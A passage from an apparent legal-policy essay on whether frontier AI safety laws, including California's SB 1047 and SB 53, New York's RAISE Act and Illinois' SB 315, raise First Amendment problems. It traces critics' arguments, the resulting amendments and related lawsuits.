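The limits on release drew the clearest free-speech attack. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, by the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, called the bill "a form of unconstitutional prior restraint on the creation of speech", meaning code. The group cited the Supreme Court's decisions in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997) and *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), which protected online content and video games but did not decide whether code is speech. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, relied on the more relevant cases *Bernstein* and *Junger*. He concluded in *A New Proposed AI Regulation in California* (2024) that much of the bill was "probably illegal under the First Amendment", but he did not mention that the Ninth Circuit had withdrawn its *Bernstein* opinion.

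The main reply came from Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. Its writers disagreed about whether SB 1047 was good policy but agreed that the First Amendment criticism was weak. They answered two theories, without naming the critics who held them:

- Weights are code, and code is speech. Lawfare replied, much as Rozenshtein does, that weights generally express nothing, and that the bill restricted them because of what they do.
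- A model's outputs are speech. Lawfare replied, much as Salib does, that the answers are nobody's expression. ChatGPT can describe how the western corn rootworm mates, a subject on which OpenAI's engineers are probably ignorant.

Lawfare expected courts to apply intermediate scrutiny to SB 1047 and thought the bill would survive. It acknowledged that California could lose if the state rejected every safety certification without reading it, or knowingly set standards no developer could meet.

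The Lawfare essay compared the limits on release to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is valid even if it keeps protesters from burning effigies. The comparison works for a test of whether a model breaks into computers, but less well for a test of whether it helps with biological weapons, because the tester has to read the model's answer. The essay also said that such help would "almost certainly" fall within an existing First Amendment exception, such as the one for speech integral to crime. The later decision in *Chiles* makes that harder to assume.

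The "prior restraint" label was also inexact, because developers assessed their own models under the bill and the attorney general had to ask a court to stop one. A requirement that an agency approve each release would have been much easier to attack on that ground.

### Shutdown and certification

Requiring an off switch should raise little free-speech risk if the rule covers only copies of a model that the developer controls. Rinehart nevertheless wrote in September 2024 that "mandating a killswitch inherently involves the First Amendment", and said he was building on a comment by John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution. But the passage he had quoted in May concerned a possible right to train a model on lawfully collected data. That right would not obviously include a right to build a model without an off switch.

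Other critics attacked the shutdown duty on practical grounds. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that invests in open-source AI, warned in a letter to Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, that hackers could exploit a kill switch. Wiener had said the duty applied only to models within the developer's control. The firm answered that the text limited the duty this way for modified versions of a model but not for the original. Adding "under the developer's control" would have settled that dispute but not Rinehart's objection.

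An early version of SB 1047 would have required developers to certify facts and predictions about a model's dangers under penalty of perjury. Chamber of Progress objected that perjury carries up to four years in prison, and Andreessen Horowitz complained that company officers would have to make "judgment calls" about which risks to include and how to describe them. Neither called the requirement compelled speech, although laws that make a company state its opinion of a risk are among the more vulnerable to challenge on that ground.

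That complaint closely resembles the reasoning in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, which the Ninth Circuit decided two weeks after the firm sent its letter. But the firm argued that the bill was unconstitutional because it burdened interstate commerce, regulated conduct outside California and was too vague. It cited *Reno*, a free-speech case, to show that unclear laws have a chilling effect, but did not claim that SB 1047 violated the First Amendment. The legislature dropped the perjury penalty later that month.

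### Audits, penalties and whistleblowers

Andreessen Horowitz objected to the audits on grounds of cost and confidentiality. It said auditors had no standard benchmarks for AI safety, and that competitors might obtain sensitive reports through public-records requests.

Critics of liability could have pressed a speech argument but did not. Chamber of Progress quoted Dean Ball's example of an attacker who asks a chatbot to polish a phishing email and uses it to break into a wastewater plant. A lawyer could have argued that the email was protected expression until someone used it in a crime. Ball argued instead that the developer could not know the user's intent, and compared the case to "prosecuting Ford because a Mustang was used in a bank heist". Rinehart attacked the bill's reasonableness standard by quoting a blog commenter who applied Learned Hand's formula to the end of the world and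 calculated that a 10% chance of losing $100 trillion would justify precautions costing up to $10 trillion.

The bill also required companies that rent out large computing clusters to identify customers who might train a covered model. According to Rinehart, the technology lawyer Kevin Bankston objected that this requirement appeared to violate the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law. None of these critics attacked the whistleblower protections.

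### The veto and the bill that followed

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) quotes Newsom's veto message at length, and his stated reasons were unrelated to speech. He thought covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards even to a large model's most basic functions. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and commissioned a group of experts to recommend a policy.

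The group reported in June 2025. In July, Wiener proposed amending SB 53, a bill he had already introduced, to add transparency rules and stronger whistleblower protections (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Anthropic supported the bill. Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group still opposed it in September, shortly before Newsom signed it on the 29th.

| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 as signed | Effect on speech exposure |
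|---|---|---|---|
| Release | No release if the risk was unreasonable | No ban; large developers publish a summary of their risk assessments | Much lower |
| Shutdown | Required before training | Dropped | Slightly lower, mainly for open weights |
| Safety protocol | Required, with safeguards against critical harm | Large developers write, publish and follow their own framework | Lower for safeguards on answers; publication still compels speech |
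| Audits | Annual, by an outside auditor | Dropped | Slightly lower |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | The same legal test, with less pressure to stay silent |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected, but only employees in safety roles | None |

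A developer that spent $1 billion on computing could have faced a $100 million penalty for a first violation of SB 1047. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million, down from $10 million in an earlier draft. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), SB 53 does not make developers liable for what others do with their models.

### Did free-speech objections cause the changes?

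Some of the changes would help California in a First Amendment case. One was dropping the release ban, which critics had called a prior restraint. During 2025 the legislature also exempted reasonable, good-faith statements from the ban on misleading claims, and let developers send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the state confidentially instead of publishing them. It excluded risks from information people can already find elsewhere, though SB 1047 had a similar exclusion.

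There is little evidence that free-speech concerns caused these changes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the 2025 amendments as responses to "opposition concerns" in general, and several clearly addressed complaints about cost or scope. The legislature raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, dropped audits that would have begun in 2030, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. It also limited some incident reporting to events that cause actual harm. The Future of Privacy Forum says critics had called the shutdown duty technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development.

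The changes also suggest that avoiding First Amendment problems was not the California legislature's main aim. If it had been, the legislature would have dropped the release ban but kept private audits, minimum security standards and a narrow shutdown duty, all of which regulate conduct. It dropped those too and kept the publication requirement, which compels speech. Disclosure was cheaper for developers and matched the experts' advice, but the resulting law does less to prevent harm and still carries some free-speech risk.

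### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York also redrafted its frontier AI bill. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on condition that the legislature amend it. IAPP's *The new frontier* reports that the amendment became law in March 2026 and brought the state "neatly into alignment with California", whose law has no deployment ban.

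GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* says the three state laws share definitions, while New York adds an oversight office and Illinois adds audits. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to NPR Illinois' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

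Two U.S. House members, one from each party, released a draft bill in June 2026. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* says the bill would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also stop states, for three years, from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models".

In the table, "unclear" means that there is no well-known example of the objection in the public debate. Someone may still have raised it in a letter or a hearing.

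| Provision | Predicted exposure | Speech-based objection | Lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE, 2025 version: no deployment at unreasonable risk | High | Unclear | None possible: the law starts in 2027, after the amendment |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE: published frameworks and risk summaries | Low for facts, higher for conclusions about risk | Sokhansanj and Arnold say state disclosure rules may conflict with the First Amendment | No known suit |
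| SB 315: published audit findings | Low to moderate | TechNet called the auditors' task "highly subjective", which could support a compelled-speech claim | No known suit; audits start in 2028 |
| All three state laws: incident reports | Low | Unclear | No known suit |
| Federal draft: address and disclose catastrophic risks | Low for facts; high if "address" means blocking answers or releases | Unclear | None possible for a draft |
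| Federal draft: three-year limit on state laws | Almost none, because it restricts states and not speakers | Unclear | None possible for a draft |

The lack of known lawsuits is weak evidence that these laws are legally safe. Most of the duties in SB 315 begin in 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, and some of the companies best placed to sue supported it. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. More developers will then have a reason to sue, including some that had no part in negotiating the laws.

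### Do opponents use whichever argument is available?

The lawsuits so far do not fit this sorting well. xAI sued over AB 2013, California's training-data disclosure law, before any state had an approval scheme for frontier models. It also brought a speech claim against Colorado's anti-discrimination law, which mostly regulated decisions rather than conversation. Akerman contrasts that law with SB 315, which does not prescribe what developers' models should say. The mismatch arises partly because legislatures seldom enact the most exposed provisions, which leaves few of them to challenge in court.

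Another explanation is that opponents start with a law they dislike and then look for arguments against it. The speech claim in xAI's Colorado complaint was one of four constitutional theories that Cahill lists. Lawyers routinely plead several theories in case a judge rejects one, so the presence of other theories does not show that the speech claim was insincere.

xAI's behaviour in California is more revealing. It sued over AB 2013, but its safety framework is dated the next day, although SB 53 compels publication too. A likely reason for the different responses is that only SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets. If so, the company's commercial interest decided which law it fought, and the First Amendment supplied one of the arguments.

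This explanation does not cover everyone. Andreessen Horowitz had investments in open-source AI to protect and opposed nearly every part of SB 1047, but it made no First Amendment claim. Free-speech groups do not always side with developers, either. FIRE republished a Los Angeles Times opinion article, *California and other states are rushing to regulate AI* (2024), which argued that established free-speech principles should guide AI rules, but the Knight First Amendment Institute defended AB 2013 against xAI. In *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, the institute's legal fellow Stephany Kim said that AI companies should not also decide "what the public gets to know about them".
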